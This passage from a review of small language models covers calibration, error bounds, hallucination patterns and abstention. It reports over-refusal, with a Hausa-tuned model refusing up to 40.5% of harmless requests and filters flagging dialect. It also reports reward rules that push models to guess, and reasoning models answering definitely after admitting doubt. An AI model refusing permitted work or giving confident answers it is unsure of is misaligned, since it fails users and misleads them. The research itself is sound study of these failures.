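A threshold that gave few errors on a small sample may have done so by chance. Shen therefore used the Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives an upper limit on the true error rate at a chosen level of confidence.

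The calculation is easiest when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of *n* right answers in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 29. After 29 answers without an error, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

Testing several thresholds takes more evidence than testing one, because one of them may look safe by luck. With 20 thresholds, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of a false certificate equally among them, leaving 0.25% for each. Certifying a threshold then takes 57 correct answers and no errors, because a model that is right 90% of the time would manage this with probability 0.9⁵⁷, just below 0.25%.

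When the sample does contain errors, the bound is the error rate at which so few errors would have only a 5% chance (or 0.25% with 20 thresholds). Shen required the bound to be below 20% and selected thresholds from the confidence levels that each model had used. Only three of the 22 combinations passed:

- Qwen2.5 14B on ARC answered 99.8% of the test questions and got 8.1% of those wrong.
- Qwen2.5 7B on ARC answered 93.3% and got 10.8% wrong.
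- Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA answered 43.6% and got 14.2% wrong.

The first two passed mainly because the models were accurate. Without any threshold, they would have got 8.2% and 12.1% of questions wrong. Confidence made a substantial difference only in the third case, where the threshold reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% but left more than half the questions to a person. In one example, Qwen2.5 14B answered a legal question about domestic violence incorrectly, with a stated confidence of 90%. Platt scaling lowered this to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%, so the system referred the question to a person.

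No model passed with an error limit of 10%, not even Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, largely because the calibration set was small. With 20 thresholds and 200 questions, a model that answers everything can make at most 8 errors, or 4%, and still pass. If its error rate were 8.1%, it would need roughly 2,000 calibration questions to pass. Failing this test therefore doesn't prove that a model is unsafe.

### Moving a threshold to another test

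The certificate is valid only if later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. To test what happens when they don't, Shen chose thresholds that met the 20% limit on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA. The table also shows results after temperature scaling fitted separately to each test.

| Model | Answered | Errors among answers | Answered after recalibration | Errors after recalibration |
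|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |

Before recalibration, all five models exceeded the limit by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Four still answered nearly every question because their confidence had not fallen along with their accuracy.

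Recalibration brought Gemma 3 12B close to the limit, but the model then answered only a third of the questions. Recalibration did not help Llama 3.1 8B, because its confidence contained almost no information for any rule to recover: its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.519, where 0.5 is chance.

Recalibration also requires questions with known answers from the new test, which a phone won't have when its user changes the subject. A correction from another task may be far off. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC, meaning almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. (Conformal methods, another way to limit errors, face similar problems under shift, and a later section covers them.)

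### Do larger models stay better calibrated?

Shen's models stated their confidence. Studies of token probabilities give a more mixed picture of how size affects calibration under shift.

Dan and Roth (2021) made an early comparison in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*. They fine-tuned BERT-type models on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on picture captions, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on MNLI, which has the same task but covers many kinds of text.

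| Model | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MNLI | ECE, SNLI | ECE, MNLI | ECE, MNLI, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny (4 million parameters) | 82.1% | 47.7% | 0.026 | 0.196 | 0.037 |
| ALBERT (12 million) | 89.1% | 67.1% | 0.009 | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| BERT-Base (110 million) | 89.3% | 69.9% | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.050 |

The smallest model was as well calibrated as the largest on familiar text, but its ECE was nearly three times as high on unfamiliar text. Its accuracy fell by 34 points and its ECE rose by 17, so its confidence probably fell only about half as far as its accuracy.

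However, the number of parameters may not be the cause. ALBERT has few parameters because it reuses the same weights in every layer, but it has as many layers as BERT-Base and was almost as well calibrated. The effect was also much smaller on a second task, recognising paraphrases, where ECE on unfamiliar text was 0.089 for BERT-Tiny and 0.076 for BERT-Base.

A temperature fitted on SNLI reduced BERT-Tiny's calibration error on MNLI only from 0.196 to 0.183. Label smoothing worked far better. During fine-tuning, it sets the target probability for the right answer to 90% and divides the other 10% among the wrong ones, so the model does not learn to be completely certain. Label smoothing helped the smaller models most, but it did not improve calibration on familiar text.

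In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered French text by removing accents or apostrophes or adding typing errors, changing 5% to 10% of the words in the stronger version. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the possible answers.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | ECE, original | ECE, altered | ECE, altered, with temperature scaling |
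|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.4% | 77.1% | 0.065 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.7% | 80.0% | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.9% | 74.7% | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.061 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7% | 78.0% | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.031 |

These changes hardly affected calibration in models of any size. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the overall quality of their probabilities did not consistently decline less than in smaller models. For Gemma, even the accuracy losses could be due to chance.

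Temperatures that Yu and colleagues fitted on correctly written French also worked on the altered text. This is consistent with Shen's result, because the altered French questions kept the same tasks and subjects and were only slightly harder, while moving from ARC to TruthfulQA changed what the models needed to know.

A stable average can still hide problems at particular confidence levels. Qwen3 14B's overall expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed when the text was altered, but when the model was about 46% confident, its accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. Most answers that changed from right to wrong were ones where the model's top two choices had been close. A system that already asks for confirmation in close cases would probably catch some of these errors.

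Larger models have a clearer advantage when the input is more heavily damaged. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested several compact decision models on text with typing errors in 20% of characters. The errors reversed 16% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8% for one with 4 billion and 6% for one with 9 billion. The effect also varied by task. The smallest model changed 28% of its decisions on HANS, where small differences in wording decide the answer, but at most 3% on descriptions of patients, which usually contain several clues to the right decision.

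P(True) may also become less reliable when text is unusual. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters could tell true statements from false ones. On simple facts, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with P(True) and with two classifiers that used its internal states. All three scores fell as typing errors, unusual word order or translation made the statements less predictable, and P(True) fell fastest. The scores also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

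Based on four Llama models, Haller and colleagues suggest that changed inputs may weaken the link between confidence and accuracy more in larger models. But a small model's score has less room to fall if it starts closer to 0.5, so the comparison has the same weakness as measuring brittleness by points of accuracy lost.

### Harder and more specialised questions

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, found that when questions require unfamiliar knowledge, small models judge their own answers about as well as larger ones do. They compared nine confidence measures on general, academic and medical questions without answer options. The table shows the results for P(True).

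| Model | Accuracy, general | AUROC, general | Accuracy, medical | AUROC, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 36.5% | 0.572 | 20.2% | 0.652 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 0.712 | 19.1% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.7% | 0.731 | 30.9% | 0.675 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.0% | 0.509 | 40.1% | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.708 | 42.2% | 0.639 |

All three small models had a slightly higher AUROC than GPT-4.1 on the medical questions. GPT-OSS 120B's AUROC was at chance with P(True) but 0.743 with the probability of the whole answer, so the best confidence measure depends on the model.

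Even when two models have equal discrimination, the weaker one is less useful because fewer of its answers are right. If each model answered only the fifth of the medical questions on which it is most confident, GPT-4.1's accuracy would rise from 42% to about 60%, and Ministral's from 20% to about 34%. These estimates assume that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

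On some specialised questions, confidence also stops ranking correct answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5, or chance level, when biomedical questions became much harder. The system's confidence scores could no longer be used to identify which answers needed checking, and recalibration cannot fix that. The study measured confidence using the answer's first token and other signals, but not P(True), which may partly explain the different result.

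### Recalibrating while the model is in use

If P(True) is more reliable than stated confidence, a model could learn from it without anyone supplying the right answers. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, developed a method called SECL that does this whenever the inputs seem to have changed:

1. **Detect a shift.** A program tracks the entropy of the model's output, a sign of its uncertainty. It adds up the amounts by which entropy exceeds its running average, and a large enough rise in this sum triggers training on the next 50 questions.
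2. **Check the answer.** The original model estimates P(True) for its own answer and for several alternatives. Small models tend to approve whatever answer they see, so 80% for its own answer means little if the alternatives get 70%. SECL therefore uses the score relative to the alternatives.
3. **Adjust the confidence.** If stated confidence and the relative score are far apart, SECL trains a small set of added weights to bring them closer. Each correction is limited. If the model states 90% and the check gives 30%, the new target is 82.5%.

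The researchers tested SECL on a stream of 2,000 questions that moved from school mathematics to general knowledge, science and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, P(True) | ECE, SECL | AUROC, stated | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
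| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |

SECL reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 56% to 78% while changing accuracy by less than a percentage point. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell in three of the four models, and Phi's confidence became almost useless for telling them apart.

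The improvement also depended on the order of the subjects. Reversing the order shrank the reduction in ECE for Llama 3.1 8B from 63% to 16%. SECL did not help Qwen2.5 3B, because the model's P(True) was less well calibrated than its stated confidence. A poor training signal can even make calibration worse. When the researchers replaced P(True) with agreement among ten sampled answers, the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B rose to 0.432.

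Because the detector responds to rising entropy, it could miss a shift that leaves the model as certain as before, such as a fluent but mistaken transcript. The stream contained no deliberately misspelled or dialect text, and the results of Haller and colleagues suggest that P(True) would be a weaker teacher on such text.

P(True) was better than SECL for deciding which questions to answer in all four models. P(True) takes about six times as much computation as stated confidence, while SECL takes roughly two to five times as much, but P(True) needs no training on the device. A developer who can accept the delay should probably use P(True) directly and fit a temperature or Platt correction on questions like those the product will receive.

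## What does a small model do when it does not understand the input?

If a small model's confidence does not drop when it cannot interpret an input, the model answers as usual. Its answers follow patterns, though they may look random, and these patterns depend on the model's size, how long it was trained and the answers in its fine-tuning data. Developers can therefore partly predict these failures and sometimes change them.

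### From repetition to invented facts

A fallback behaviour is what a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) compared how often models repeat themselves, produce degenerate text (the same pattern repeated with small changes) or invent facts.

The researchers created uncertainty by asking for more facts than exist. One of their 95 prompts began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five colours. They then classified each item in the model's list as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier item.

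The clearest comparison used Pythia, a family of eight open models with the same training data. The smaller models mostly repeated items. The larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented items where the smaller ones repeated them. Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens, then invented more as training continued. Instruction tuning generally had a similar effect too.

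Ivgi and colleagues also asked models about people who do not exist, for example for a list of manga by "Haru Tanemura". None of the Pythia models abstained. Those with fewer than 1 billion parameters invented about 15% of the answers, and larger ones invented over 30%.

These prompts made abstention unlikely, because Pythia models only continue text, and the natural continuation of a numbered list is another item. But the trend held even when the researchers stopped specifying 25 items in the prompts about real subjects. Repeats fell from 16.4 per list in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

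A similar progression occurs in reverse within a single answer. Pythia 12B usually listed correct items first, then made-up ones, and finally repeated itself. Once a loop begins, it tends to continue. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which each repetition of a sentence made another more likely, until the probability levelled off at a high value.

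A program can easily detect loops by dividing the number of different tokens in an output by the total number of tokens. Ivgi and colleagues found that this ratio is typically 0.7 to 0.8 for Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens. When weaker models wrote biographies, it fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. No similar calculation reveals invented facts, which have to be checked against a source outside the model. A very small model's failures can therefore be easier to detect than a larger model's, even if they are more frequent.

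Choosing tokens more randomly, a common way to reduce loops, can remove this advantage. It made Pythia 12B repeat itself less, but the model then invented more items and gave fewer correct ones.

### Newer small models mostly invent

Current small models train on far more text than Pythia did, and most are instruction-tuned. If the pattern holds, they should mostly invent facts when they lack knowledge.

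*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 code-writing models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on 270 programming requests that they could not properly fulfil as written. Many of these requests named a software package that does not exist. The four models with 7 billion parameters or fewer responded with made-up content 77% of the time, compared with 40% for the five models with at least 80 billion.

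Only 1.5% of the invented responses were degenerate, such as placeholders, repeated text or missing answers. Most of these came from two large models that reached their output limit while still reasoning. Two-thirds of the invented responses were confident and had no caveat. Only 4% of those from CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B included a warning to the user, compared with 29% for the three models that invented least. So at around 7 billion parameters, failures are no longer easy to see.

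In this study, larger models made things up less often, the opposite of the trend among Pythia models. One likely reason is that many newer models can decline a request, which the Pythia models never did. The effect of size is uncertain because the four smallest models all date from 2023 or 2024 and most of the others are newer. Two models from the same family, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, each made something up on 46% of requests.

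The models handled misspelled package names much better than fictional ones. They invented something 14% of the time when a request misspelled the name of a real package, compared with 94% of the time when it named a fictional JavaScript package.

Model size also affects where errors occur in a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how the share of unsupported factual claims changed from the start of an answer to the end. It rose from 63% to roughly 72% for Qwen3 0.6B, and from 11% to about 28% for Qwen3 32B.

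Bigger models' error rates grow faster within an answer, and Chakrabarti concludes from this that bigger models are less reliable. But the 32B model was far more accurate at the end of its answers than the 0.6B model was at the start. Shortening answers might remove many of a large model's errors, but even the first sentence from a very small model needs checking.

Newer models still produce loops. Gemma 3n's Persian transcripts, for example, contained many. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs overall. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models, so model family seems to matter here too.

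### The best blind guess

Fine-tuning influences whether a model invents an answer and which one it invents. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to how a model learns from questions it cannot answer.

If pretraining has already linked a question to its answer, the model can learn to use that link during fine-tuning. If it has not, the model can still reduce its average error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

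P(unfamiliar) = the single distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, s)

The sum runs over all the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, s is the desired answer or reward for each example, and L is the loss. The guess does not depend on the question.

Suppose half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives each of the four options a probability of 25% has an average loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If it gives B and C 50% each, the loss falls to −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. No fixed guess has a lower loss. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would learn this guess and keep using it for unfamiliar questions after training.

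They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with questions from MMLU, measuring how familiar each question was by the probability the model assigned to the right answer before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model. In the training data for both, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in one version's data, but were all B or C in the other's.

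The two versions of the model differed only in their unfamiliar training examples. Both favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the version whose unfamiliar training examples had evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each option, and the other moved towards 50% B and 50% C. The unfamiliar training examples must have caused this difference.

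An experiment with TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, extended the result to "I don't know". Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the model:

- With the correct answer to every training question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar training questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
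- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned to training questions at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

A model therefore has to see "I don't know" on the questions it cannot answer, and not just see it often. (The next section covers training for abstention.)

This may matter especially for small models, which are often trained on answers generated by larger ones. A small model stores fewer facts, so more of those answers will contain facts it has never learned. Fine-tuning on them would teach it to produce confident details regardless of whether they are true. This is plausible, but Kang and colleagues tested only a 7-billion-parameter model, so it still needs to be tested across model sizes.

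The test questions resembled the training questions in style and were unfamiliar only in the knowledge they required, so it is less certain that a model reacts the same way to dialect or garbled speech. Whisper's tendency to transcribe noise as stock phrases looks similar, since those phrases require no information from the recording.

### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning also trains a model to make a blind guess when it does not know the answer. The model learns to give whichever response earns the most reward on average in those cases.

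Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

Abstaining scores 0, and answering has a higher expected score only if the model's confidence, *p*, is above 0.6. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and scores −1.75 on average.

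In another version, abstaining also lost 3 points. The expected score from guessing, 5*p* − 3, is never below −3, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining, and better if there is any chance of being right.

The trained models behaved as this arithmetic predicts. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost nothing for abstaining abstained more often, while the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more often. A scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention also creates an incentive to guess. A developer who trains a model to maximise such a score can expect it to answer every question.

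For longer texts, developers often use a reward model, a separate program that predicts how good an answer is. A reward model also guesses when it cannot check an answer. If the unfamiliar answers in its training data mostly had high scores, it will guess high, and the language model trained with it will learn to invent details.

Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. When Llama lacked knowledge, its answers were mostly wrong and had low scores, so the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims low. In biographies written after training with this reward model, 64% of the claims were true, compared with 53% with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 47% with ordinary fine-tuning. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%, in the same order.

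The model trained with the cautious reward model improved partly by claiming less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, the model with ordinary fine-tuning described a yellow dog and its owner. The cautious model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. This answer is less informative but much safer for someone who cannot check it.

### Does safety training work in less-used languages?

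A model that repeats itself or invents a film plot usually does little harm. A failure becomes unsafe when someone acts on a false answer, when the model helps with a harmful request because it doesn't recognize the harm, or when someone in danger gets no usable reply. Developers train models to handle these cases, but much of that training is in English.

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether safe behaviour carries over to ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. They wrote harmless and harmful requests set in the same local situations, in English and in the African languages. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how well it handled the risk and for its language quality.

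| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 65.8 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 24.2 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 70.0 | 50.6 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |

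The first three models' safety scores were 36 to 44 points lower in the African languages than in English, while Gemma 4 31B's was 19 points lower and GPT-5.6 Luna's only 2. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, which its developers adapted to African languages, scored lower than Qwen3.5 4B in English but about 15 points higher in the African languages. Better knowledge of the language therefore seems to help, even when model size stays the same.

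A model can get a low safety score even if it rarely helped with harmful requests. Azime and colleagues often saw what they call "incidental non-assistance", in which a model fails to help because its response is broken or incomplete, not because it recognised harm. Someone with an urgent, legitimate question would get the same kind of useless text.

A high refusal rate can be a misleading measure of safety. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful requests in Hausa to Qwen2.5 7B and counted all of its responses as refusals. By that measure the model was perfectly safe, but 96.2% of the refusals were of low quality, and many did not engage with the request at all. On 200 harmless requests, the model scored only 26 out of 100 for helpfulness.

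This accidental safety may not last, because a model that gets better at Hausa without learning to recognise harm in Hausa could start to give competent answers to dangerous requests.

Safety training in Hausa helped, but every version had a drawback. After fine-tuning on 3,000 Hausa examples, Qwen2.5 7B wrote better refusals but wrongly refused 40.5% of the harmless requests. Adding 7,000 machine-translated examples reduced wrongful refusals to 24.5%. A further round of training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced them to 11%, but about 95% of the refusals were again of low quality. Every version refused all the harmful requests, so the refusal rate on those requests does not show the differences between versions.

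Weak language skills may not explain every failure. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, attributes safety failures to models detecting harm internally but not acting on it. If that is right, developers may be able to adjust when a model refuses without retraining it in the language, although the refusal could still be badly worded. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety learned from widely used languages does not reliably carry over to other languages unless the model also trains on some text in them.

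The way people write a language also affects how well models respond. Many Bangla speakers type it in Latin letters or mix it with English, Hindi or Urdu. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) gave six models the same offensive or harmful messages in different written forms. On average, the models responded appropriately to 78% of messages in Bangla script, 77% in mixed language and 68% in Latin letters.

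TigerLLM, a 9-billion-parameter Bangla model, rarely complied with harmful requests written in Latin letters. But it responded appropriately to only 33% of messages in the same script that were rude without asking for anything dangerous. Kabir and colleagues suggest that the model did not understand the text, so its low compliance is another case of accidental safety.

### Small filters miss harm and block harmless messages

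Many products also use a safety filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers. Small filters suit phones because they add little delay, but they too have difficulty with unfamiliar language.

In the tests by Azime and colleagues, nearly half of the filters scored 53% or less at telling harmful from harmless requests in the African languages. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the two groups were roughly equal in size. Some filters, including those in the Llama Guard family, mainly missed harmful requests, while others mainly flagged harmless ones. Larger filters were not always more accurate, as the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma did better than the 27-billion-parameter version.

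Safety filters can also miss harmful messages that use local slang. *TWGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B missed 43.6% of unsafe messages in Taiwanese usage. The errors were systematic, and many of the missed messages used indirect hostility or colloquial expressions.

Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the safe messages in that test, but even this rate can affect many people. If a service received 10,000 messages, 10 of them harmful, a filter with these rates would catch about 6 of the harmful messages, miss 4 and block about 260 harmless ones.

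False alarms are probably more common for some groups. *Not Safe for All* (2026) and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) both cite earlier research in which automatic moderation disproportionately flagged African American English as offensive or harmful. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how filters trained mostly on standard English can both overlook local insults and flag innocent local expressions in Singapore, where people mix English with words from Malay, Tamil and Chinese languages.

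Preference training may add to the bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models' accuracy at matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American English, and that they often scored the White Mainstream English version of a text higher. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to avoid African American English even when its user writes in it.

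A small filter can work well in a particular language. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters on English and African-language examples, and it was competitive with filters up to 30 times its size. In the Bangla tests, three existing filters with 4 to 8 billion parameters let through 30% to 63% of unsafe requests, depending on the filter and the written form. A filter with 237 million parameters, trained on all the written forms, let through 1% or less.

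The Bangla result is probably optimistic because the training and test messages came from the same collections. Also, most of the harmless test messages were product complaints that a program had turned into customer-service requests. A filter could learn to recognise those complaints without learning to tell an innocent question about medicine from a dangerous one. A developer should test the filter on ordinary questions from Bangla speakers before relying on it.

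*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) studied filters that check each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. Translating users' requests did more damage than typing errors. Only filters below 10 billion parameters missed significantly more harm, while those with 12 to 30 billion tended to block more harmless actions.

### Garbled commands to devices

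A model that controls a device often writes a call to a function, such as one that changes the brightness of a screen. If it invents a function that does not exist, the device's software can reject the call. A valid but mistaken call, such as the privacy-mode command in the tests by Choi and colleagues, is more dangerous because the device will carry it out.

The blind-guess account gives a reason to expect such errors. If every fine-tuning example pairs a request with a working command, the best guess for an unintelligible request is a common command. Adding unintelligible requests paired with "Please repeat that" should change the guess. This prediction follows from the experiments on trivia and multiple-choice questions, but developers would need to test it on real commands and recordings.

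Models may be more likely to guess when a request is phrased as a command. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, models invented something for 58% of impossible requests phrased as bare instructions and 44% of those phrased as casual questions. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups contained different requests and the margins of error overlap. The effect would still matter for devices, since people usually give them instructions rather than ask them questions.

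Ordinary software can limit the damage without relying on the model to detect inputs it does not understand. It can reject unknown functions and unsafe values, and ask the user to confirm before the device unlocks a door or turns on an oven. Mistakes that are easy to undo, such as switching off the wrong lamp, may not justify the extra question.

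## Can a small model learn to say that it does not know?

A model that knows little has more reason to decline questions than one that knows a lot, and the decision may also be easier. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can reply "I don't know", while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough. The article, which summarises a paper of the same title by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), argues that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. In the extreme case, a program that always replied "I don't know" would need almost no computation and would never make an error.

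The argument shows that a small model can report its limits, but the Māori example is an easy case. A model with 4 billion parameters has learned something about most subjects. It may have learned what a drug treats but not the dose, which puts it in the same position as the larger model that has learned some Māori.

Ordinary training also doesn't produce a model that declines to answer. A model that always said "I don't know" would predict ordinary text very badly, so pretraining discourages that response. Later training could correct this, but scores that count only right answers reward guessing. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. OpenAI's newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

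### How often small models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set models 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer. The score follows the same rule:

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partly right answers and abstentions score zero. Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

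The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, which has since tested many newer models. The table covers three models from its *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) and an earlier report (2026), two from Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, and one from a September report by Artificial Analysis (2026). The shares are approximate because most come from rounded published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
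|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13% | 70% | 17% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15% | 70% | 15% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 30% | 62% | 8% | 67% |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 7% | 86% | 7% | 92% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 9% | 33% | 58% | 79% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 72% | 72% |

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. It was 80% for Qwen3.5 4B, 82% for the 9B model and 88% for the 397B model. The largest model was the most likely to guess when it lacked the answer, which is consistent with the Māori argument, though it made fewer errors overall because it knew more. But the 4B model gave wrong answers to 70% of the questions even with an explicit instruction to decline when unsure.

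Models of about 1 billion parameters show most clearly that size alone does not determine whether a model can say that it does not know. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), Qwen3.5 0.8B scored −89, which means it got at least 89% of the questions wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, scored −1 because it declined to answer nearly all of them. Differences in training are the most likely explanation.

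The two Liquid AI models also support this. Both store about 8 billion parameters and use about 1 billion per token, but the newer one got 33% of the questions wrong, compared with 86% for the older one, and slightly more right. Together AI, which hosts the newer model, attributes the drop in wrong answers to a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at the limits of the model's knowledge. Liquid AI also lengthened the training, changed the tokenizer and added step-by-step reasoning, so the effect of that stage is unknown. Reasoning alone probably didn't cause the drop, since the company's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking also reasons before answering and scored −83, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*.

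Small models can now have some of the lowest hallucination rates among models of any size. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and only two Gemini 4 models have lower rates, both at 4%. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its results can't be compared with those in the table.

### Questions that nobody could answer

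*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that called for abstention. Some questions left out a necessary detail, as when someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others involved false premises, unclear requests, matters of opinion, unknown answers or facts that might have changed since training. A language model judged whether each response declined or expressed doubt. People checked a sample of its judgements and found 88% correct.

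Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined to answer about equally often when they should have. The rate depended far more on the type of question than on model size, ranging from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a medical set with missing information.

Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, often invented missing details, and some gave a definite answer after writing that they were unsure. Letting them reason more raised accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally reduced abstention further.

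Kirichenko and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model through post-training. Overall, this improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing background details. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention.

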